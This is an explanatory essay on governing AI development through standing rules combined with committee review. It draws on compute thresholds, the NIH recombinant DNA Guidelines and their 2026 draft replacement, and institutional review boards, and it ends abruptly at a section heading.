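# Standing rules with independent committee review for governing AI development

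## Why combine standing rules with case-by-case review

Standing rules with committee review is a two-level way of governing risky work. Standing rules are published requirements that apply to every case of a given kind until someone amends them. In case review, a review committee with a fixed membership and a written procedure makes a decision or recommendation about one named project. The standing rules include a sorting rule that determines which cases are exempt, which get a quick check and which go to the committee for full review. The United States has governed recombinant DNA research in roughly this way since the 1970s, and by 2026 lawmakers and companies had built versions of it for artificial intelligence.

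In AI, the thing under review is usually a model, a very large collection of numbers (its parameters) in a fixed arrangement. Training sets those numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes it as a process in which a computer repeatedly exposes the model to data and adjusts the parameters. After training comes deployment, when the developer uses the model inside the company or offers it to customers. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. Review can come before training, when the developer loses little by stopping, or before deployment, when there is a finished model to test.

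### One project through both levels

Imagine a company that wants to build a model to help vaccine laboratories. It plans to take an existing mid-sized model and continue its training on virology papers and laboratory records. (The company, its country and the rules there are all invented.)

The standing rules in this country require every developer to protect its models from theft, keep a list of its training data and test each finished model for certain dangerous abilities. The sorting rule exempts small models with no biological data from review, much as the US biosafety rules exempt whole classes of experiment. Somewhat larger models go to a single officer, who checks a form within a week. The committee fully reviews any project that uses a very large amount of computation or has training data covering dangerous pathogens. The vaccine model is too small to need full review because of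 its size, but it goes to the committee because its training data cover dangerous pathogens.

The committee has seven members, including biologists, security engineers and a lawyer. They read the list of data sources, question the company's scientists and find that some of the papers describe changes that help viruses spread between mammals. They approve the training on condition that the company removes those papers, and they withhold approval of deployment until they have seen tests of the finished model. They write down the reasons for their decisions.

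The value of case-by-case review depends partly on whether the committee's decisions are binding or are advice that the company may decline. It also depends on how independent the committee is from the company in appointment, pay, access to information and removal. A committee can be independent in some of these ways but not others. For example, if the company cannot dismiss the members but chooses which documents they read, they may still miss important ones.

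Over the next two years eleven more companies bring similar projects, and the committee imposes the same condition on nine of them. The agency that writes the standing rules then adopts that condition as a rule, so a developer that removes the listed kinds of paper and passes a named test now needs only the quick check. Another of the projects exposes a danger that nobody had listed, and the agency adds a new class of data to those that require full review. Without such amendments the committee would keep answering the same question, and each new company would have to guess the answer or wait for it.

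### Fixing the answer in advance or judging each case

Lawyers have long debated the choice between fixed rules and case-by-case judgment, usually in terms of "rules" and "standards". *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from LawAI, an institute for law and AI, repeats Frederick Schauer's example, in which "Speed Limit 55" is a rule and "drive safely" is a standard. The speed limit forbids some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving, but drivers and police can both check a speedometer to see whether it is being followed.

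In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) treated the choice between the two as a question of cost. Rules typically cost more to create, because someone has to work out the answer before any case arises. Standards cost more to use, because people must work out what the standard requires before they act, and an adjudicator must work it out again afterwards. When people can find out cheaply how a rule applies to their plans, they are also more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is settled only after they have acted.

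Kaplow distinguished this from the question of how detailed a law should be. A rule can be a single number or a hundred pages of categories, and a judge can weigh one factor or twenty. The distinction matters for two-level systems because rule-writers can write a more detailed rule if they find that too many cases reach the committee.

Kaplow's adjudicator judges past conduct, whereas a review committee normally decides before the project starts. The developer therefore does not have to guess how the committee will rule, but it does have to wait for the decision.

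In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947), the US Supreme Court considered whether a public authority may decide a case first and write the rule later. The managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred stock while the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator, was considering plans to reorganise the company. Under the plan then before the Commission, those purchases would have given them more than 10% of the new common stock. The purchases involved no fraud and no rule prohibited them, but the Commission refused to let the managers profit. The Court rejected that order in 1943 because the Commission had based it on court precedents that did not support it. The Commission then reached the same result based on the statute and its own experience with reorganisations, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

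The 1947 opinion holds that an agency with the power to make rules for the future should use them, as far as possible, to fill the gaps in its statute. But it also holds that the agency must be free to proceed case by case when it could not reasonably have foreseen a problem, when it has too little experience to turn a tentative judgement into a fixed rule, or when the problem is too specialised and variable for a general rule. Within those bounds, the choice of method lies mainly with the agency.

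All three are easy to find in frontier AI. Testers may discover an ability in a finished model that the rules don't list. The tests for that ability may be only a few months old, with hardly any results to compare. The danger may also depend on who gets access and under which safeguards, and these change from one release to the next.

A drawback of case-by-case decisions is that they can apply new principles retroactively. The managers in *Chenery* lost their profit under a principle that did not exist when they bought the stock. The Court replied that every first case has some retroactive effect, which must be weighed against the harm of a result contrary to the statute. Requiring review before training reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a developer that fails to get permission may already have bought the chips.

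Justice Felix Frankfurter (1946) objected instead, in a memorandum written while the case was pending, that the Commission had decided "a case at large", with no link to general considerations. He thought that departing from a general rule in suitable circumstances was an ordinary part of law. More recently, Lawson and Postell (2024) have argued that lawyers read far too much into *Chenery*, and that there should be a strong presumption against agencies making law through individual decisions. Their argument concerns the American constitution, not a committee that a company sets up for itself. Frankfurter's objection applies more widely. If a committee approves one project and refuses another without giving a general reason, the next applicant can't rely on the decisions and the rule-writer can't turn them into a rule.

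### An illustrative cost model

Some invented numbers show when writing a rule is worth the trouble. Let R be the hours it takes to write the rule, r the hours it takes to apply it to one case, and s the hours of a full review. A share p of cases still goes to full review once the rule exists. Over n cases, review alone costs ns, and the two-level arrangement costs

R + n[(1 − p)r + ps].

If R = 600, r = 10, s = 100 and p = 0.2, an average case takes 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28 hours instead of 100. The rule saves 72 hours per case, so it makes up for the 600 hours spent on it after nine cases.

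| Cases before the rule is obsolete | Review alone (hours) | Two levels (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 740 |
| 8 | 800 | 824 |
| 9 | 900 | 852 |
| 24 | 2,400 | 1,272 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 3,400 |

With 24 cases, the two-level arrangement takes little more than half the resources of review alone. If the technology changes and the rule is useless after five cases, writing it was a waste. In general, the rule saves resources once n exceeds R / [(1 − p)(s − r)], which here is 8.3. The saving depends on how many cases the rule covers before it goes out of date, not on how many years it lasts. A rule about a routine laboratory technique may cover thousands of cases in that time, while a rule about the largest training runs may cover only a handful.

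The share p matters nearly as much. The rule must last for 14 cases to save time if half of all cases still need full review, and for 67 if nine in ten do. Rule-writers can try to lower p with a more detailed rule, but the returns shrink quickly. Suppose another 200 hours of drafting cuts p from 0.2 to 0.1. Over 24 cases, the total falls only from 1,272 hours to 1,256.

The model leaves out most of what people disagree about. It has no term for wrongly approving a project or wrongly refusing one, and these errors can easily outweigh the hours saved. Suppose a single wrong approval does damage worth 10,000 hours of work. Then a rule that raises the chance of one by 0.72 percentage points per case cancels the saving of 72 hours. If the damage is a hundred times as large, an increase of less than one in ten thousand is enough. That is a reason not to decide the most dangerous cases by rule,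 however little time the rule takes to apply. It does not show that committees should review everything, because committees make mistakes too, and one that must review all 24 projects has less attention for each than one that reviews five.

Wrong refusals are harder to notice than wrong approvals, because a bad approval may end in an accident, while a project that never ran leaves little evidence of what it would have achieved. The model also leaves out delay and unequal treatment. Three months of waiting may cost a developer far more than a hundred hours of a committee's time. Researchers have measured how much review boards differ when judging the same study on human subjects, and a fixed rule at least gives the same answer to everyone who reports the same facts.

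### When a rule's proxy stops tracking the risk

People can apply a rule easily only if it depends on something they can measure. Danger can seldom be measured in advance, so rule-writers use a proxy, such as speed for dangerous driving. LawAI calls it "governance misspecification" when the proxy fails to serve the rule's purpose. Such a rule may be overinclusive, covering cases it shouldn't, or underinclusive, missing cases it should cover.

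American export controls on supercomputers show how fast a standing rule can go out of date. The government wanted to keep powerful computers away from countries that might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons, and it defined "supercomputer" by speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second. The limit was 195 in 1991. As LawAI recounts, ordinary foreign computers kept catching up, and the Clinton administration raised the limit to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996, 12,300 in 1999 and then three times in 2000, ending at 85,000. By the late 1990s buyers could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on a single machine could keep that much computing power from them. The government kept using this measure of speed until 2006.

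AI law uses training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, as a similar proxy. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵, which would take roughly a thousand such chips a year at that speed. A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that the computation alone would cost about $7 million at the European threshold and $70 million at the American one.

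Training compute is an attractive measure because it is easy to apply. The model report *Thomson* (2026) follows the EU's hardware-based method, which calculates the compute for each block of identical chips by multiplying their number, running time, peak speed and the average share of that speed in use. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, since they have to reserve the chips. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the EU expects developers to give notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they have. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check the use of chips without seeing the model's design. The measure is also harder to game than a test score, because a developer who trains with less compute, using the same methods, normally gets a weaker model.

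Training compute is a weak indicator of risk because the two are only loosely and indirectly related. Heim and Koessler explain that more compute tends to reduce a model's errors on its training task, smaller errors tend to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk.

A fixed compute threshold works less well over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes better algorithms as the most widely discussed threat to these thresholds, because they keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability. In an older example from LawAI, cheaper chips and better methods together cut the cost of training a basic image classifier to 93% accuracy from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. As this happens, models below the threshold become more capable, and smaller and poorer organisations can afford to cross it.

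Computation after training raises a separate difficulty. A model can now do better than its training compute would suggest by making many attempts at a problem or reasoning at length before it answers. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10²⁴ in a model that uses more computation when answering. The figures are illustrative, not measured, but they would put the second model well below both thresholds. Heim and Koessler had already reported estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

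*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a training threshold works only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the threshold remain harmless. Training spread across many small sites would undermine the monitoring. Better algorithms and heavier use of computation after training undermine the assumption that these smaller models are harmless.

Sara Hooker, an early critic of compute thresholds, concluded that fixed ones are shortsighted and likely to fail. Heim and Koessler accept much of her evidence but still defend thresholds, largely because they have a different use in mind. They want a threshold to serve as an initial filter that picks out models for closer study, with safeguards chosen by testing what each model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise says that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.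 In the two-level model, training compute may serve in a sorting rule but should not replace the committee's decision. Ansari, who thinks thresholds are far from sufficient, also keeps them as a first screen.

That defence works better when the sorting rule flags a harmless model than when it misses a dangerous one. Reviewers can clear a harmless model after some hours of work and some delay, but the committee never hears of a model the rule misses. A sorting rule that relies on a crude proxy therefore needs a low threshold, or some way to call in cases that fall below it.

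The AI Act combines a fixed compute threshold with decisions about individual models. The European Commission's *Article 51*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities and so poses "systemic risk", the category that carries extra duties. The Commission may also place a model in that category, whatever its compute, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A developer above the threshold may contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission must amend the threshold when technical change makes that necessary.

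It takes judgement to decide when that moment has come, and whether to raise or lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while evidence that the models above it are fairly harmless would be a reason to raise it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose regular review periods, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. LawAI also recommends periodic review, along with a statement of purpose in the text of the rule so that nobody mistakes the proxy for the goal. It acknowledges that there is little evidence for purpose clauses, and that the evidence on many existing reviews is discouraging because agencies often treat them as a formality.

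An agency can amend its rules quickly if it wants to. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China, so Nvidia redesigned its chips to fall outside the limits. A year later the department extended the controls to the redesigned chips and waived the usual 30-day wait before a rule takes effect. But Nvidia had been able to sell those chips in China in the meantime.

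## The NIH Guidelines and biosafety committees for recombinant DNA research

One of the longest-running two-level systems governs research with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, usually to put them into a living cell. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of biomedical research, writes the standing rules, known as the NIH Guidelines. Each university or research institute sets up its own institutional biosafety committee to review individual experiments. Researchers may not start work that needs the committee's approval until they have it.

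### From a moratorium to written rules

In July 1974 a group of scientists led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues around the world to pause two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin-making abilities they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that bacteria can copy. It had no legal force, but researchers largely complied. The letter also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee, and that October NIH created what became the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, or RAC.

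About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could restart if the precautions matched the estimated danger, and that a few experiments should wait. NIH issued the first Guidelines in June 1976. These assigned each kind of experiment to one of four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed suite. Riskier work also required weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The Guidelines banned several classes of experiment, including most of those described in the first part of Berg's letter. NIH had almost no data on the danger yet, so it erred on the strict side.

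### How the Guidelines sort experiments

The current NIH Guidelines date from April 2024. NIH says their purpose is to specify safe practices for making and handling recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids, which include DNA, RNA and laboratory-made versions of them. Section III contains the rule for sorting experiments into tiers. MTSU (2026), a university in Tennessee, summarises the upper tiers for its researchers, and UC San Diego's *NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* outlines the lower ones.

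| Section | Typical experiment | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| III-A | Giving a microbe a drug resistance it is not known to acquire naturally, where this could weaken control of a disease | The NIH Director and the local committee approve first |
| III-B | Working with genes for toxins that kill at less than 100 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight | NIH's Office of Science Policy and the local committee approve first |
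| III-C | Putting recombinant genetic material into a human participant | The local committee approves first, along with the other regulators of clinical trials |
| III-D | Modifying agents that cause human disease | The local committee approves first |
| III-E | Growing cells that contain at most two-thirds of a virus's genome | The researcher registers the work with the committee on starting it |
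| III-F | Routine cloning in a harmless laboratory strain of bacteria | Nothing; the work is exempt |

Section III-E also applies to any covered experiment that the other sections do not mention. The committee still reviews the registration, but the researcher can begin the experiment without waiting for that review. This default is sensible in a field where most experiments are harmless, but it depends on the rule-writers having already thought of the dangerous ones.

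Using *E. coli* K-12 to produce a harmless fluorescent marker protein is exempt from the NIH Guidelines, so a laboratory can begin the same day. This strain has lived in laboratories for so long that it survives poorly in the human gut.

Now suppose the protein is a toxin with an LD50 (the dose that kills half of the test animals) of 50 billionths of a gram per kilogram. The experiment then falls under Section III-B, which overrides the usual exemption for K-12. The head of the laboratory assesses the risk, proposes a containment level and sends the protocol to the local committee. The Office of Science Policy must also approve it. If the toxin were a hundred times weaker, the laboratory would not need a new decision from NIH, because the Guidelines, as UTHealth Houston reproduced them in 2018, record a specific approval for cloning toxin genes in K-12 when the LD50 is between 100 billionths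 and 100 millionths of a gram per kilogram.

If the same laboratory later moves the gene into a bacterium that infects people, it needs the local committee's approval under Section III-D. A trial in which doctors inject the gene into patients' tumours comes under Section III-C. A single line of research can therefore pass through most of the tiers, and each change of host or purpose may need another review. The lethal dose is a closer proxy for danger than training compute is for AI, because it comes from measured harm in animals, but it doesn't measure how easily workers might inhale the toxin.

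### Who sits on the local committee

The Guidelines require each biosafety committee to have at least five members who together can judge the safety of the proposed work. At least two members, with no other tie to the institution, must represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. Institutions that work at the higher containment levels must also appoint a biological safety officer to the committee. Members may not take part in reviewing a project they work on or have a direct financial interest in, except to answer the committee's questions.

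The committee's independence is limited. The institution appoints the members, employs most of them and pays for the committee's staff. At least two members must be outsiders, which is a large minority on a committee of five, but the minimum is still two on a committee of fifteen. The outsiders do not depend on the institution for their careers, which may matter more than their votes if they are willing to ask awkward questions in a meeting whose minutes the public can read. The committee's access is better than its independence, since it sees the full protocol and examines the facilities, the procedures and the training of the people who will do the work.

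### Releasing whole classes of experiment

The strict rules of 1976 did not last long, because scientists could test some of the fears behind them. In June 1977 infectious disease specialists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. In 1979 NIH scientists reported putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into K-12 and exposing mice to the bacteria. The bacteria infected the mice with polyoma far less readily than the virus itself did.

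NIH relaxed the Guidelines in steps as this evidence came in. A revision that took effect in January 1979 lowered containment for many experiments and exempted several classes, including work with recombinant DNA that never enters an organism and with combinations of genes that occur in nature. In January 1980 NIH moved most experiments in K-12 to the lowest containment level, and within a few years it had exempted most of them. Much of the work with brewer's yeast and *Bacillus subtilis*, a common soil bacterium, is now also exempt.

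NIH also replaced the outright bans with case-by-case review. Experiments involving the drug-resistance transfers and potent toxins that it prohibited in 1976 now need its approval under Sections III-A and III-B. For weaker toxins in *E. coli* K-12, NIH went further by approving a whole class of experiments in advance and publishing the approval for every laboratory to use.

NIH could release these experiments from review because thousands of laboratories were doing similar work with the same few organisms. A mistake about E. coli K-12 would have shown up in one of them, and new experiments with it seldom differed much from earlier ones. There is less evidence about unusual organisms, and NIH has kept or added review for them.

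Gene drives are the most recent example. These genetic elements pass to more offspring than ordinary inheritance would allow, so they can spread through a wild population from a few escaped animals. NIH (2024) announced new rules for organisms carrying them in April 2024 and put the rules into effect that September. Laboratories must now use at least the second of the four containment levels, and NIH tells committees to consult people who know the technology and the local ecosystems. According to Virginia Tech's *Revisions to the National Institutes of Health Guidelines* (2024), the proposal drew on recommendations from NIH's national advisory committee on new biotechnology. That committee succeeded the RAC and by then no longer reviewed individual experiments.

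### Human gene transfer and the end of national case review

The RAC's best-known reviews concerned human gene transfer, in which doctors put genetic material into a person, usually to treat a disease. From the 1980s investigators had to submit trial protocols, which the committee discussed in public before advising the NIH Director. The first approved trial of a gene therapy began in 1990. In 1997 NIH gave up its power to approve or refuse these trials, leaving the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, as the federal body that could block one. The RAC continued to discuss novel protocols in public, but investigators could decline its advice.

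Jesse Gelsinger died in September 1999 at age 18, four days after doctors at the University of Pennsylvania gave him a modified virus carrying a gene for a liver enzyme. He had a mild form of the enzyme deficiency and had been controlling it with diet and drugs. The RAC had discussed the trial years earlier. NIH found afterwards that investigators in other trials using the same type of virus had not promptly reported most of their serious adverse events to the agency, although the Guidelines required it. The RAC's earlier discussion could not make up for the lack of prompt reports, because the events occurred while the trials were running.

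As the field matured, the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, recommended in 2013 that the review be narrowed. It thought the RAC should take up a protocol only if other bodies could not review it adequately and it involved something unfamiliar, such as a new type of vector (the virus or other carrier that delivers the gene). NIH adopted a similar test in 2016 and relied mainly on local oversight bodies to request national review. Few protocols reached public discussion after that.

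NIH (2018) then proposed ending the national review completely, and NIH (2019) ended it on 26 April 2019. NIH's main reason was that investigators had to send protocols, amendments, annual reports and adverse events to both NIH and the FDA, a duplication found in no other area of clinical research. The FDA had by then licensed gene therapy products, and NIH argued that there was no longer enough evidence of special risk to justify special oversight. Local committees continued to review biosafety but left consent forms and most medical questions to the review boards for human subjects.

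NIH received 43 comments on the proposal, few of which supported or opposed all of it. Several commenters objected that genome editing had raised new unknowns and that no other body discussed individual trials in public. NIH replied that the RAC, renamed the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, would still discuss trends in public. This only partly answers the objection, because a discussion of trends may not reveal what a particular investigator plans to do to a group of patients.

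Another objection was that some local committees lacked the expertise to review clinical trials and relied on the RAC's discussions. NIH answered that local committees had always reviewed these trials, that it expected them to bring in experts where necessary, and that doubting their ability would undermine their authority. It offered no data on how well the committees reviewed trials. NIH also stopped updating its database of gene transfer trials, which some commenters wanted to keep as a resource for local reviewers. It acknowledged that the database held more detail than is standard for other clinical research.

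One commenter thought the small number of public reviews since 2016 was misleading, because the RAC's own members might have chosen more protocols for review if allowed to. If so, the number was low partly because of who could refer cases. A committee that relies on others for referrals can seem unnecessary just because it receives few.

### The draft policy of August 2026

Until recently, outsiders generally had to ask an institution for its committee's minutes. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* now requires institutions to post the minutes of every meeting held since 1 June 2025 on a public website. The change came from an NIH notice of March 2025, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). CITI Program's *NIH Reinforces Transparency in Biosafety Oversight with New IBC Requirements* reports that NIH also began publishing the names and roles of committee members.

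On 19 August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) set out a draft policy that would replace the Guidelines altogether. Whether the Guidelines apply depends on the technique a researcher uses, so a laboratory can work with a dangerous natural virus without being subject to them. The draft instead covers laboratory research that poses a known or potential risk to human health and involves natural agents of human disease, genetically modified cells or organisms other than plants, toxins, or prions (misfolded proteins that spread and destroy nerve tissue). Most of these differences come from a side-by-side summary by NIH (2026).

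| | Guidelines in force | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids | Biohazards to human health, whether natural or modified |
| Genetically modified plants | Covered | Outside the policy unless the work involves another listed hazard |
| Covered work not listed elsewhere | Notice to the committee on starting | Full committee approval before starting |
| Approval by one member or a small group | No | Yes, for listed lower-risk classes |
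| Institution's filing with NIH | Committee registration, with yearly updates | Written assurance, which NIH must approve, for up to four years |
| Incident reports | Available through freedom of information law | Institution posts all of them online |

The draft has three categories of review. NIH and the local committee must both approve work with new or emerging agents that have no recommended containment level. Both must also approve a first request to relax containment for agents in the two highest of four risk groups, which rank microbes by the harm they do to people, and a first request to go below the second containment level for gene drive organisms. The full local committee decides on most other work, including research with natural microbes from those two risk groups and with the toxins on the federal list of "select agents". A single member or a subgroup can approve lower-risk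 classes of work, such as research with well-characterised cell lines, and can refer difficult cases to the full committee.

When NIH agrees to lower the containment for a high-risk agent, it would publish the decision, and local committees could then approve such work themselves. This would formalize what NIH did with toxins in E. coli K-12 and make a decision on one case a rule for later applicants. A survey respondent quoted by ABSA International (2026), the professional association for biosafety, had asked for a similar measure, a shared database of work that NIH had already reviewed and found safe.

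The draft may add red tape for some laboratories, although NIH says it removes "red tape for low-risk research". Putting a fluorescent marker gene into E. coli K-12 is exempt today. The draft requires approval before work starts on modified microbes from the lowest risk group and on plasmids (small rings of DNA) carrying marker genes, even if only one person has to give it. But the draft also covers only research with a known or potential risk to human health. How much of the exempt work would need approval therefore depends on how NIH interprets that phrase, which the final policy should clarify.

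The list of cases for NIH, by contrast, no longer names drug-resistance transfers or the most potent toxins, the two concerns that go back to Berg's letter. Some of this work may fall under another policy. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes White House rules of 28 July that restrict "dangerous gain-of-function research" according to its possible consequences, replacing earlier rules based on a fixed list of pathogens. NIH has paused projects it identified as possibly falling in that category until it works out how to apply the rules.

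Local committees would still need at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution. They would have to assess the risk themselves instead of relying on the researcher's assessment, and their approvals would expire after at most three years. They would also have to review project changes that could affect safety, check that laboratories follow the conditions of approval, and study accidents for lessons. Institutions would have to tell NIH within 24 hours, or as soon as they learned of it, about a possible laboratory infection, a release that could endanger the community, or any incident at the two highest containment levels. They would also have to report any failure to get a required approval. The draft has no provision protecting committee members from removal.

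Laboratories could also send confidential reports of near misses to a new national data centre. NIH could not use these reports to punish an institution unless the event had led to an infection or a release into the environment. People are more willing to report mistakes when they do not expect a penalty, so the centre may learn about weaknesses that do not appear in the public reports.

NIH is taking comments on the draft until 19 October 2026 and may post them after reviewing them. NIH considered more than two hundred comments before the draft, and the views on record from that period mostly favour a wider scope. NIH (2026) recorded support for a wider scope from people at the University of Chicago's biosafety committee. In another session, with campus safety managers, NIH (2026) heard that smaller institutions would find the change harder because they have fewer resources.

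ABSA International also supported covering natural pathogens and toxins, and proposed three tiers of its own. Its lowest tier would let some routine work proceed with registration alone, an option the draft does not offer. It also asked NIH to let institutions decide whom to appoint as community members, because the current limits on distance and perceived conflicts of interest leave few people who are eligible and willing. That would make the seats easier to fill but would weaken one of the few checks on whom an institution can choose.

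NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) scheduled the final policy for autumn 2026. The policy would take effect six months after publication, and the 2024 Guidelines apply until then.

### Accidents, compliance and the charge of self-regulation

Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists had by then done countless recombinant DNA experiments and that, as far as he knew, none had harmed public health. This record is the usual evidence for the system's success, but it is weaker than it seems because the danger may have been small from the start, as tests in the late 1970s suggested for K-12. No comparable country let its laboratories work without precautions, so it is hard to tell whether the Guidelines prevented accidents.

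Records of laboratory infections do not settle the question either. *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research*, an article in the advocacy outlet The Defender, reports that molecular biologist Alina Chan cites a 2024 review in *The Lancet Microbe* that found roughly 300 infections among laboratory workers between 2000 and 2021. She thinks the true number is higher because reporting is voluntary. But the review includes infections from natural pathogens that the Guidelines do not cover. Nobody knows how many experiments the 300 cases came from, so we cannot use them to calculate an infection rate, let alone compare laboratories with and without a good committee.

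Evidence on compliance is patchy and not very reassuring. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group campaigning against biological weapons, asked several hundred committees for their minutes and reported that many rarely met or kept poor records. The group opposed much of the research, but the Guidelines entitled it to request the minutes. In ABSA International's surveys of 2025 and 2026, several biosafety professionals asked that their committees have the same standing as those that oversee research on human subjects and animals. The respondent whose comment had the most support from other participants in the published extract complained of "*wildly* different interpretations of laboratory safety" and asked NIH to check how effective each committee is. Another respondent warned of administrators with no laboratory experience "rubber stamping" approvals.

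These are anonymous remarks from people who chose to answer, so they cannot show how common the problems are. But NIH seems to take the concern seriously. Its director invited institutions to consider whether their biosafety committees get the same support as the other two kinds when announcing the reform in September 2025. The public minutes should let researchers study many committees without requesting records one by one and compare, for example, how often committees ask for changes to similar protocols.

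The system also depends on NIH funding. NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* applies the Guidelines to every relevant project at an institution that receives NIH support for recombinant research, even if a company or charity pays for that project. The draft would extend this to institutions with any NIH funding. A private firm that takes none can follow the rules voluntarily, and many do, but NIH cannot punish it for stopping. NIH's main sanctions are adding conditions to a grant, suspending it or terminating it, which can do serious harm to a university with hundreds of grants but do not affect a company financed by investors. ABSA International recommends a single framework for assessing risk that would apply regardless of who funds the research.

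The oldest complaint is that scientists regulated themselves. Molecular biologists called for the moratorium, dominated the meeting at Asilomar and advised NIH on the rules, then benefited each time the rules were relaxed. The meeting also concentrated on laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, two subjects that people outside the field might well have put on the agenda.

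Outsiders soon had a part in the system, and they did not simply obstruct the research. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a panel of local citizens studied the question. After several months of hearings, the panel recommended letting the work proceed with somewhat stronger safeguards than NIH required, and the council agreed. In the 1978 revision, NIH added more public members to its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC). NIH also relaxed its rules after experiments and expert reviews that anyone could examine, so critics could dispute the evidence rather than take the scientists' word for it.

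This is a fairly good answer for K-12 and similar organisms. It is less convincing for pathogens that could start a pandemic, because a single error may be enough to start one and there can be no long record of harmless mistakes to learn from. Chan wants binding rules for that research from "someone other than the researchers doing the work and the agencies paying for it". Local committees do not meet that test, because they belong to the institutions whose work they review. NIH does not meet it either, and under the draft it would continue to fund the research, write the rules and decide the hardest cases.

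## Institutional review boards and the evidence on how they decide

A university with a biosafety committee usually also has a committee that protects the people who take part in its research, known in the United States as an institutional review board. Researchers may not enrol anyone in a study that needs the board's approval until they have it, and the board can later stop the study by withdrawing approval. Much of the evidence on how well review committees decide comes from these boards, because the United States has about 2,300 of them and several may review the same study.

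### The Common Rule and its three routes

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began observing hundreds of African American men in Tuskegee, Alabama, some of whom had syphilis. Penicillin had become the standard treatment by 1943, but nobody offered it to the men until the press exposed the study in 1972. Two years later Congress required institutions that applied for federal health grants to set up review boards, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

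Federal departments adopted a shared set of standing rules, the Common Rule, in 1991. It is now the first part of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and 19 other departments and agencies apply some version of it to research they conduct or fund. The FDA has its own similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever funds them.

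The sorting rule has three routes.

| Route | Typical study | Who decides | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | An anonymous survey | Someone who knows the rules well, but not the investigator | None |
| Expedited | A small blood sample from healthy adults | One experienced board member | Usually none, but yearly if the FDA regulates the study |
| Full | A trial of an unlicensed drug | A meeting with a majority of the board, including a non-scientist | At least once a year |

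A study normally qualifies for expedited review only if it fits a category on a published list and poses no more than "minimal risk", meaning harm or discomfort no greater than people meet in daily life or a routine examination. People can disagree about what counts as minimal risk, since daily life is more dangerous for some people than for others. An expedited reviewer can approve a study or ask for changes, but only the full board can reject it.

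A board must have at least five members with varied backgrounds, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members may not vote on research in which they have a conflicting interest. To approve a study, the board must find that the investigators have minimised the risks and will choose participants fairly, obtain informed consent and protect privacy. The remaining risks must also be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge. Studies are sorted mostly by rule under the Common Rule, but "reasonable" is what lawyers call a standard, so the board must use its judgement on this hardest question.

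If the board refuses a study, it must give written reasons and let the investigator respond. University officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they can't approve one that it has refused. The board may suspend or end a study if the investigator breaks the conditions or participants suffer unexpected serious harm. The university still appoints the board's members and employs most of them, so the board is only partly independent of it.

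Individual board decisions have little influence on the standing rules. The agencies revised the Common Rule in 2017 to reduce paperwork and protect participants better, widening the exemptions and ending yearly review for many low-risk studies. NIH had relaxed its biosafety rules based on laboratory evidence, but there was no comparable evidence about the boards. Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, had pointed out that the United States had no national mechanism for systematically gathering evidence on how board review affects research.

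### Sending one study to many boards

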